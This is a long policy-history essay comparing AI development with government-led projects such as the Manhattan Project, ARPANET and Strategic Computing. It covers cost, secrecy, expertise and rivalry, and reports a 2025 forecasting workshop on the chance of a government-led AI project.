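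The same ARPA office that later built ARPANET took over as the main funder of AI research after 1962. Until then McCarthy and Minsky's group at MIT had consisted of a room, two programmers, a secretary, a keypunch machine and a few students. ARPA's money created large centres at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford. One MIT programme spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The arrangement was looser than ARPANET's. The state funded the research, universities carried it out, and for about ten years the researchers largely decided what to work on.

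Most early AI researchers worked on programs that manipulated symbols according to rules of logic. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a simple perceptron could not learn some basic distinctions, and interest in neural networks fell further.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to build a new kind of computer that could reason from stored knowledge. Users were supposed to tell it what they wanted and leave it to work out how to do it. The ministry formed a consortium with the country's computer makers and created a central institute in Tokyo.

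The researchers chose Prolog, a language in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for a chain of reasoning that answers a question. A computer can explore many chains at once, so they built machines with many processors working in parallel. The largest had 512 processors (IPSJ Computer Museum, *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*). The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*).

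The machines worked, but Japanese computer makers did not want the technology. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, according to a New York Times report reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. During the ten years of the project, ordinary processors had improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy special machines for logic.

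Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it is unfair to judge the project by its products because its purpose was basic research for the benefit of the whole world. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about sales. But the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged in 1992 that it had fallen short of its grand goals, and later AI systems owe little to its methods because they learn from data instead of following rules written by people. The New York Times cited the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers as one benefit. Ishikawa reports that the project employed only about 100 young engineers, so the newspaper's estimate must include many people outside the institute.

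The American armed forces had made a similar mistake in the 1950s, when they paid for several ways of making electronics smaller and missed the integrated circuit. But American companies were working on other approaches, so the mistake did little harm. Japan's computer makers also kept their ordinary product lines, which limited the damage there.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Japan's announcement alarmed American politicians and started what Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, describes as a global AI race lasting more than a decade. The main American response was a military programme. DARPA complained in its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), that military computers could not adapt to surprises. It gave the example of a radar that was tracking four aircraft flying close together. When they suddenly split up, the radar kept pointing at the middle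 of the group until it lost all of them. Programmers needed several days to correct the fault.

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years of its Strategic Computing programme. It promised three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Companies would build these using university research. The programme eventually cost $1.0 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002).

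Robert Kahn, who had helped design the internet's protocols, conceived the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would allow faster computers, these would run better AI software, and the software would give machines general abilities such as vision and reasoning. Kahn wanted to follow whichever research went well. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications with deadlines, because Congress and the armed forces were more likely to pay for those. The published plan contained both ideas, so engineers had deadlines for a self-driving vehicle before anyone knew how to make a computer recognise a road reliably.

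DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant before either could do what the plan had promised. The Navy received two useful planning systems, and the research on speech recognition met or exceeded its goals. Software for scheduling military transport reportedly saved enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the programme's spending on AI. DARPA also helped prove that computers with thousands of processors could work. But these computers were hard to program, and one of their main makers, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Nobody built the broad machine intelligence that was supposed to be at the top of the pyramid.

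Poor management was partly to blame. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long, and budget cuts disrupted the work in 1986 and 1987. They think the larger problem was that the plan depended on parts nobody had invented. The managers of the Apollo programme could coordinate thousands of contractors because the parts were available or within reach. The same was largely true of the Manhattan Project, whose physicists understood fission before the Army built its plants. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but later stopped paying for it, and they never saw all the records they asked for. They nevertheless conclude that the money was probably spent as well as in any government research programme.

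Neural networks were a small part of Strategic Computing, and most of DARPA's AI money went to systems based on hand-written rules. Roland and Shiman (2002) mention neural networks as a research trend that had faded before the programme ended. But in 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a van that the programme had helped to pay for, so DARPA was supporting an early version of the method that later succeeded.

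### From Toronto to Google

A few university groups kept working on neural networks through these decades. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. This let researchers train networks with several layers, which could learn the distinctions that the perceptron could not. Bell Laboratories was the main company working on neural networks. Its researchers used them to read handwritten numbers, and banks later used the technology to process cheques.

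Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the military funding of AI in the United States. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives both public and private money, provided modest funding for a research network he led.

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest for programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph. Their neural network was wrong 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the best rival entry. It had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs that other university researchers had collected. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

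Florey's penicillin team at Oxford is the closest earlier parallel to the Toronto researchers. Both were small university groups with modest public and charitable grants, working on an idea that most companies had ignored. Both then needed a partner with far greater resources, which the Toronto researchers found more easily. They formed a company with three people and no products, and Google bought it in 2013 for a reported $44 million after an auction. Leung dates the start of AI's commercial phase to the same year.

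In January 2014 Google also bought DeepMind, a London start-up, for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in 2010 with money from private investors, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. DeepMind had shown that one program could learn to play several Atari video games from the screen image and the score. As part of Google, it could afford to lose money for years. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. After the sale, DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

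In 2017 eight people, most of them Google employees, made the next major advance by publishing a design for neural networks called the transformer. Earlier language networks processed a text one word at a time. A transformer compares each word with the others in the text to determine which ones matter for its meaning. During training it can make these comparisons at the same time, so the work can be spread over many chips.

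The transformer's history resembles that of the transistor at Bell Laboratories. In both cases, a company with a very profitable near-monopoly could afford open-ended research and published the result, and other firms then built on it. The transformer paper's eight authors had all left Google by 2023, and several had founded companies. Unlike Xerox, though, Google put its own invention to use, and had transformers in its search engine by 2019.

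### OpenAI and its successors

OpenAI did the most to turn the transformer into a product. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started it in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion, of which it received only about $130 million. In 2018 its researchers trained a transformer with 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strengths of a network's connections. Two years later they trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

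In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error was roughly proportional to N<sup>−0.076</sup>, where N is the number of parameters, as long as the model had enough data and training. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduced the error by about 16 percent. This was a small gain for a large expense, but it was unusually predictable, so managers could plan around it.

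OpenAI's donors could not pay for models that kept growing tenfold, so in 2019 it created a company whose early investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and also supplied the computers. Whittle's Power Jets had also relied on a larger company's equipment, but its only customer was the British government, while OpenAI gained millions of customers after it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

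In 2021 a group of researchers and managers, including Dario Amodei, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction on safety. Fairchild Semiconductor began in much the same way. Anthropic's early money came from wealthy individuals, and Amazon and Google later invested billions.

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou, China, in 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also ran, had bought thousands of AI chips for its own research and paid for the new company, much as Ernst Heinkel had paid for von Ohain's jet engine out of his aircraft business. DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 cost less than $6 million. This figure excludes the cost of earlier experiments, staff and buying the chips, so it does not show that a small laboratory could have done the same.

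### Industry's share of models and computers

Companies now produce nearly all leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a list of notable models from Epoch AI. This research group selects models that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are frequently cited.

| Origin of notable models, 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 91.6% |
| Industry and universities together | 5 | 5.3% |
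| Universities | 1 | 1.1% |
| Other | 2 | 2.1% |

The report has no separate category for governments, but at most two of the 95 models could have come from a government laboratory working alone. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The list is hand-picked and cannot include secret military systems, but it would have to miss a great many of them to change the overall picture. It also shows little about who funds research, because a company's model can use ideas that university researchers published years earlier.

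AI supercomputers have also moved into private ownership. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 machines. In 2019 the most powerful was Summit, a US government computer at Oak Ridge. By March 2025 the most powerful was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion, and was more than 50 times as powerful as Summit.

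Over the same period, companies' share of the total computing power in the dataset rose from 40 to 80 percent. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading private machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. At those rates, the ratio of private to public performance would grow about eightfold in six years. The exact shares are uncertain because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and governments and companies may hide some machines.

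Epoch AI estimates, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and related data on chip ownership, that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These figures are more recent than those of Pilz and colleagues, but they count chips wherever they are rather than individual supercomputers, so the two sets cannot be joined into one trend. Both show that governments own only a small part of the total.

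### The leading developers at the end of 2026

The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates of how much computing power five American-owned developers were using in December 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Origin | Legal form and owner | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-profit, 2015 | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | 1.74 million |
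| Google DeepMind | London start-up, 2010, merged with Google's own laboratory in 2023 | Part of Google, which the listed company Alphabet owns | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | Founded by former OpenAI staff, 2021 | Public benefit corporation | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Company laboratory | Part of the listed company Meta | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | Start-up called xAI, 2023 | Part of Elon Musk's SpaceX | 0.62 million |

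The estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between its AI researchers and its other businesses. Stanford HAI estimates the world's total at 17.1 million, so these five developers used roughly a third of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. OpenAI's directors are appointed by its non-profit foundation. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation held about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. The foundation had formal control, although it had supplied little of the money. Anthropic gave the power to choose a majority of its board to a trust whose members own no shares in the company.

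The leading Chinese developers are also companies, but the state has more ways to influence them. Leung notes that a 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with substantial public investment. State bodies have bought 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. Funds owned by several city governments have invested in Zhipu, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Since 2023, developers have had to register chatbots with a regulator before offering them to the public. The companies still start the work themselves and keep the results, so their models are not government-led projects in the strict sense. DeepSeek in particular became prominent with private money.

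OpenAI and Anthropic resemble start-ups in how they fund their work, but not in size. By late 2025 each was using more computing power than Meta's main AI laboratory. Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them and have needed repeated outside investment. OpenAI and Anthropic also own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI reports that they rent computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026. Some of these suppliers are also their shareholders, and Google competes directly with both companies.

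## How far AI resembles the technologies that governments led

Six conditions help explain why a government led the development of the atomic bomb. The bomb cost more than any private organization could pay, and it had no commercial customer. Scientists understood the principle well enough to plan the work. The project needed secrecy and depended on scarce experts, and the United States was at war. If the same conditions hold for AI, governments may take over from the companies that lead today. These conditions are only a rough guide, however. ARPANET was cheap and unclassified, and a government still led it. Wartime Germany met several of the conditions and never built a bomb.

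### Cost

In 2020 it seemed that only a state could afford an all-out effort to build advanced AI. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme as benchmarks. Each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year, a share equal to about $80 billion when the paper was written. No AI laboratory then had even a few billion dollars a year. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) put the project's total cost at about $30 billion in modern money and suggested that AI might attract that much worldwide over several decades.

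Amazon alone plans capital spending in 2026 of about seven times that amount. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the October forecasts of four large technology companies. The table compares them with American GDP, taken as roughly $32 trillion.

| Spender | Amount per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | $195–205 billion | 0.6% |
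| Microsoft, 2026 | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | $135–145 billion | 0.4–0.5% |
| All four companies | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |
| Manhattan Project, average for 1943–45 | About $100 billion at today's scale | 0.3% |
| Manhattan Project, most expensive year | About $130 billion at today's scale | 0.4% |

The four companies' $740 billion is 2.3 percent of a GDP of $32 trillion, seven or eight times the Manhattan Project's average share. The share would be between 2.2 and 2.4 percent for any GDP from $31 trillion to $34 trillion.

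But this spending is spread across four competing companies and uses besides research. The companies are building separate data centres, some outside the United States, and their chips also run search engines, choose advertisements, answer users' questions and serve thousands of businesses that rent computing power. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses. Counting buildings is fair, since most of the Manhattan Project's money also went on plants. But the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford made material only for the bomb and would have been nearly worthless if it had failed, whereas a company whose AI research fails can use its data centre for something else.

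A single developer's computing bill is a closer match for the Manhattan Project. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, which is 0.16 percent of GDP, or about half the project's average share. That money pays for serving customers as well as for research, so the largest AI project is probably still smaller relative to the economy than the Manhattan Project was, but it is privately funded.

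Private money could run out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five technology companies may spend up to $828 billion this year, and that worry about this spending helped push share prices down sharply in October. If investors stopped funding AI, the state might be the only body able to continue. So far investors have not stopped the spending. The four companies' combined forecast rose from about $640 billion in January to more than $720 billion in October. Microsoft did cut its own forecast by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald notes that this was because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

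American research has also shifted toward business since Apollo. According to the Washington think tank ITIF, research and development by American businesses grew from 1.9 percent of GDP in 1964 to 2.6 percent in 2024, while the federal government's own fell from 0.62 to 0.28 percent. Cost is now a much weaker reason for the government to lead than it was in 1942.

### Customers other than the state

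Governments were the only possible buyers of atomic bombs. The Congressional Research Service treats Apollo as a similar case, because the government was the customer for the rockets and they did not need a commercial market. But Vermeer observes that commercial uses have driven the development of AI, whereas military uses dominated discussion of nuclear technology. The leading AI companies already have a large commercial market, so the government has less influence as a buyer than it had over the first makers of integrated circuits.

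The argument that AI resembles the technologies governments led depends on what future systems can do. A system that could break into any computer network, or guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, would be dangerous to sell freely. The government could make itself the only legal buyer, much as Congress banned private ownership of reactors in 1946. But nobody was selling nuclear electricity in 1946, so that ban cost the economy very little. An AI system that could do those things would probably also be excellent at ordinary programming and medical research, so banning its sale would cost much more. Of the six conditions, AI most clearly fails the one requiring that a technology have no commercial customers.

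### A known principle and a plan of work

Levin and Maas argue that whether a huge sum of money can bring a technology much closer depends on the problem's *surface area*, meaning how easily many people can work on separate parts of it at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the parts of the problem were. By 1942 scientists had divided it into tasks such as separating isotopes and designing explosives, and contractors could start on several of them at the same time. Levin and Maas call this period the *runway*, when researchers have made the main discoveries and a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project could finish the work within several years.

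They suggest six signs that a field has reached the runway:

1. Researchers can list the sub-problems that remain.
2. They can estimate how much progress a given amount of money, data or computing power will buy.
3. Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
4. There are several approaches to try in parallel.
5. Experiments give results quickly.
6. Laboratories, investors and governments behave as if they know how to use much larger sums.

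In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached the runway, largely because nobody was spending as if it had. Investors now are spending that way. This spending is the sixth sign and the easiest to observe, but it can mislead, because investors may only be paying for more of the products that already sell. The third, fourth and fifth signs are also fairly clear. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of equipment, developers can run many small experiments side by side, and a computer can mark a model's answers in mathematics or programming almost at once.

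The first two signs are more doubtful. The scaling results of 2020 gave developers a formula for how extra computing power reduces a language model's average error, but the formula does not predict when a model will be able to do a human expert's work. Martin and Halina object that scientists do not understand the principles of intelligence or even agree on how to recognise general intelligence in a machine. Everyone on the Manhattan Project, by contrast, knew after the test in New Mexico that the bomb worked. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, takes the opposite view. It describes the AI race as relying on "known math and model architectures" and says the remaining work is mostly refinement and getting access to chips.

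Martin and Halina probably ask for too much certainty. Roosevelt approved the bomb project when his advisers could say only that the critical mass lay between 2 and 100 kilograms. Developers likewise do not need to know exactly how much computing power advanced AI will take. But the physicists had good reason to think some amount of uranium-235 would be enough. There is good evidence that enough computing power will produce advanced AI, but it comes from the past success of larger models rather than from a theory.

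Automated research could make the plan more definite. Levin and Maas doubt that money can buy insights, since hiring twice as many scientists does not produce twice as many discoveries. Developers already use their models to write code and help with experiments. If the models become good enough to do most AI research, a developer could buy research labour by buying chips, and the third sign would become much stronger. Automated researchers would still need chips for experiments as well as for running the models, and some discoveries would have to wait for earlier ones. The last step might also be a cheap idea that nobody can schedule. Levin and Maas consider this unlikely because the Manhattan Project, Apollo and other comparable achievements needed large-scale engineering. But every example they give is a very large project, so the examples cannot show that large projects are necessary,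 and the transistor came from a department with a budget of about half a million dollars a year.

AI researchers therefore have at least a rough plan of work, and a crash programme would probably speed up their progress. DARPA made a similar judgement in 1983, when it started Strategic Computing, but it was too early. Levin and Maas reply that even if nine such attempts fail, the tenth could still succeed.

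They were wrong, however, about who could make the attempt. They defined a crash programme as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which they thought would put it beyond the private sector. Companies have since increased their spending by more than that, which leaves a government less to add. Ten times OpenAI's computing bill for 2026 would be $500 billion, or 1.6 percent of GDP, four times the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year. Merging projects would be cheaper but achieve less. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 the five leading American developers together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100 chips, only about 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. In 1942 there was no private bomb project, so the government's money made a much greater difference.

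### Secrecy and the hard step in production

In one respect, AI needs secrecy even more than the atomic bomb did. Soviet engineers with a stolen bomb design still had to build reactors, but someone who copied a trained AI model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, would get the result of a very expensive training run without paying for it. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the threat of espionage a main part of his case for a government project.

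AI would also be harder to keep secret. Its development involves tens of firms and countries, which makes its spread much harder to limit than that of nuclear weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Google published the transformer in 2017, and developers around the world use it. A government could still protect the weights of the best models and companies' unpublished methods, but it would not have to run the laboratories to do so. DuPont and Union Carbide, for example, kept the Army's secrets as contractors.

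Some critics of the Manhattan Project comparison argue that governments take over a technology only when its production includes one hard step that they can deny to rivals. Armies cannot fight without electricity, steel, explosives and computers, but private companies make most of these in the open. A government can keep a bomber secret by protecting the last few steps, such as its detailed design, without owning the power stations and steelworks behind it. On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception because bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are so hard to make that a state that controls them controls the weapon. If AI is a general input like electricity, the armed forces can buy it from companies and combine it with their own secret data and equipment.

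The best reply is that AI does have a hard step, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few organisations have. The American government already restricts exports of these chips to China, which suggests that it sees them as the hard step. A rival that stole a finished model's weights would avoid that step, so the government would have a strong reason to help guard the weights.

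This reply explains why a government might want to control chips and security, but not why it would have to take over the developers. Export restrictions deny chips to rivals while leaving American companies in private hands. The history also contradicts at least the strict form of the original argument, because governments have led projects for reasons other than denying something to a rival. ARPA led the development of a network and let people publish its design, and Britain nationalised Power Jets after sending the engine and its plans to the United States.

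### Physical and non-physical technologies

Vermeer, who works at RAND, compares how governments have tried to control four technologies. He finds they have been much better at controlling physical things than knowledge or software. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on bomb material, weapons tests and missiles, all of which inspectors can look for. Nuclear secrets matter too, but a government cannot recover a secret once it has leaked, and other scientists can discover it independently.

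His example of failure is encryption, the use of codes to protect data. In the 1970s publicly funded academics invented methods that anyone could use, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop that funding. The government later classified strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Determined users abroad got them anyway, and American software companies lost sales. Some later products still accepted the weak codes designed for export, which left those products open to attack. The restrictions largely collapsed in the years after the National Academies criticized them in a 1996 report.

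The first four columns below follow Vermeer's ratings, and the last applies the same tests to the leading AI models of 2026.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No | Yes |
| Physical assets that a state can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not finished models |

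Vermeer thinks which precedent suits AI depends on how dangerous it is and what it takes to develop. If it is dangerous and needs large resources and equipment that a state can monitor, nuclear controls could be a useful model. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and prefers something like the rules that genetic engineers agreed among themselves in 1975, after voluntarily pausing some of their experiments.

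The newest and largest AI models do fit the first description, as someone who favours nuclear-style control could point out. They run on chips, which are physical objects, and a few American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. But as researchers find more efficient methods, it takes fewer chips to match an older model, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. A dangerous ability could therefore be as controllable as bomb material at first and as hard to control as encryption a few years later.

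Even when a state can control the physical assets, it may not need to lead the project. A government that could track chips might license and inspect private developers, much as the United States has licensed private reactors since 1954.

### Scarce expertise

Martin and Halina stress how unusual it was for so many of the world's best nuclear physicists to be in one country, working towards one aim. AI researchers work for competing companies in several countries, and many would refuse to move to a remote government laboratory. Li (2025), a director at a research institute in Beijing, makes a broader version of this argument in *America's Genesis Mission*, about a new American programme expected to use the national laboratories' supercomputers for AI. Li thinks that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough doesn't suit AI. A Chinese institute has an interest in discouraging an American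 crash programme, but Martin and Halina reached a similar conclusion without that interest.

Expertise is still scarce, since few people have trained a model at the largest scale. This scarcity gives a government a reason to work with the organisations that employ the experts, but it does not show who should be in charge. The Army obtained DuPont's engineers by hiring the company, and could hardly have recruited them one by one in time.

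Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, writes that the comparison between AI and fission breaks down quickly, but that institutions surviving from the Manhattan Project could help with AI. These include the US Department of Energy's laboratories, which have long experience with secret work and very large computers. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) instead attributes the atomic bomb to decades of open research and investment in talent, which a three-year programme could use but could not have created. If so, a government that wants an advantage in AI might gain more from funding universities steadily than from gathering existing experts in one place.

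### War and rivalry

Rivalry between the United States and China is the closest parallel to conditions in the 1940s. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to acquire advanced AI. A paper on international security from OpenAI suggests that the closest precedent may be the early Cold War, when several powerful technologies together changed military thinking. Levin and Maas explain why rivalry could suddenly intensify. While advanced AI seems far away, states lose little by cooperating. Once one government believes that money alone could produce it within a few years, it has to assume that its rival has reached the same conclusion, and each may start a crash programme for fear that the other will.

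The United States and China are not at war, however, and their rivalry could also be a reason for restraint. If an AI far more capable than humans would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China would have reason to treat an American project to build one as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project succeeded. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* calls this the Manhattan Trap. In 1942 Germany did not know about the Manhattan Project and could not have bombed Oak Ridge, but a large modern data centre is easy to find and China has nuclear weapons.

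Private developers can also race without a government in charge. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds that the reasons AI developers give for continuing their work are strikingly similar to those that bomb scientists gave. Companies also compete for customers and investors. Rivalry therefore makes it more likely that someone will build advanced AI quickly, but it makes government leadership more likely only if officials think the companies are too slow, too careless or too easy to spy on.

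Gibbons argues that nuclear comparisons of this kind are sending American AI policy in the wrong direction. She says analysts have neglected three subjects: who has the authority to act, how safety works in the two fields, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. On authority, she sees a likeness between an American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that affects millions of people. But a missile does its damage within about half an hour of the order, while a released model does harm later, when many different users apply it to crime or sabotage. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Policies that concentrate on a single dangerous decision, or on winning a race to a finished device, could therefore miss much of the risk. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with these threats.

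AI would more closely resemble a weapon if a company kept a very powerful system for its own use instead of releasing it, or if a government took one for military use, because a few people would then control what it did. That resemblance does not make government leadership look safer. The president's power over nuclear weapons already gives one person in government great power. Members of Congress have proposed laws to limit it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Moving AI from a company to the state would change who held the authority, but would not divide it among more people unless Congress also wrote rules to do so.

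## How likely a government-led AI project is

The US government has good reasons to control AI chips and guard secrets, but weaker reasons to run AI development itself. Anderson-Samways and Delaney collected their historical cases for a forecasting workshop. The cases pointed to a 59 percent chance that advanced AI will be government-led, but the workshop's participants settled on 34 percent.

### The 2025 workshop

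Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy met online for three hours. Between them, the experts had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and two large AI companies, among others. Each participant first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then saw one another's forecasts, looked at the historical data, discussed their disagreements and made final forecasts, which the organisers averaged. They did not have to agree.

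*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports forecasts about an AI system that would make leading research teams ten times faster at finding better algorithms and designs. In principle, someone could test for this speedup by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI made after 2022 and other teams one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which team produced which. Participants assumed that such a system would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035. They estimated the chance that it would come from a government-led project in the strict sense, meaning that the government both controls development and acquires the result.

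The forecasters' average was 28 percent and the policy experts' was 40 percent. Participants also gave 90 percent confidence ranges for the answer an ideal, fully informed forecaster would give, and on average these ran from 11 to 61 percent. With eleven participants, one person changing their estimate by 33 points would shift the overall average by three points. The experts knew more about Washington, while skilled forecasters have a better record on questions about the next year. There is little evidence about which group does better over ten years, so neither figure is clearly preferable.

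The participants also divided the 34 percent among five routes.

| Route | Chance | An argument for it | An argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | The government could use talent from several companies without picking a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Contract with one company | 9% | The company would gain money and some legal protection for work it already wants to do | Congress may be slow to provide the money |
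| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban the research in companies and hire their staff | Government laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
| Nationalisation | 4% | A sudden disaster could make officials want to act fast | Staff might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | The Defense Production Act already lets the president put government orders first | Companies are trying to build the system anyway |

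The figure for nationalisation is low partly because of how the organisers defined it. A takeover counts only if it happens during the final development project. A company the government bought before that project began would count as a government laboratory, and if the government bought it afterwards, the project would not count as government-led. Two participants thought a later purchase was more likely because officials would first want to see impressive results. Britain bought Power Jets after its engines had flown, so an AI company nationalised in the same way would fall outside the 34 percent.

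Participants thought that if a government-led project succeeded, there was a 46 percent chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control it. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 16 percent chance of a military or intelligence project. The main argument for military control was that national security would be the reason for starting the project. However, the Department of Energy has more experience with supercomputers, and a military project might have to exclude the many foreign researchers who work at AI companies.

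### Why the historical data changed few minds

Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the historical data, but mostly by small amounts. Their first forecasts predicted their final ones very closely. The data were too imprecise to justify a large change.

Participants also had reasons to think AI was different from the past cases. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, because of its free-market principles or its lack of experts. Four thought the system might arrive within a few years, before slow-moving officials had a plan. One noted that government-led technology projects had become rarer since the Cold War. A count of past projects leaves out these present-day considerations, so it was reasonable for participants to give estimates well below 59 percent.

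Participants may have given megaprojects too much weight. They most often named these as the class of past projects that had changed their minds, and the government had led most of them. But OpenAI's computing bill for 2026 is large enough by itself to count as a megaproject, and it is privately funded.

### Metaculus and AI 2027

Anderson-Samways and Delaney compare their result with other predictions, including one from the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2025, its users gave a 13 percent chance that "transformative AI" would come from a "government project". Both terms differ from the workshop's definitions, so the lower number does not necessarily mean that Metaculus users disagreed with the workshop.

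In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the government enters a close partnership with the leading American developer by 2027 and controls the developer's main decisions about training and release. Aschenbrenner expected some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028. As of December 2026, neither has happened, but both dates are still ahead.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since made its forecasts for the technology earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. If they are right, a government that has not yet started to take charge of AI development has about a year to do so.

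### Leung's model of states, firms and researchers

The workshop estimated a probability but did not offer a theory of how governments behave. Leung had proposed such a theory in 2019, based on the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. In it, the state, firms and researchers each have their own goals, resources and constraints. Whether they cooperate or clash depends on how these fit together, and the fit changes as the technology matures.

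Leung divides each technology's life into three phases. In the first, emergence and promise, research shows what might be possible. In the second, commercialisation and proliferation, firms turn the research into products and sell them widely. The state comes to depend on those firms for the best technology, and both have an interest in supporting research. In the third, consolidation and contestation, the state tries harder to keep knowledge, skilled people and products from reaching foreign adversaries. This conflicts with firms' wish to sell abroad and researchers' wish to publish.

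| Technology | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | From 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | From 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | From 1991 |
| AI | 1956–2012 | From 2013 | Not reached by 2019 |

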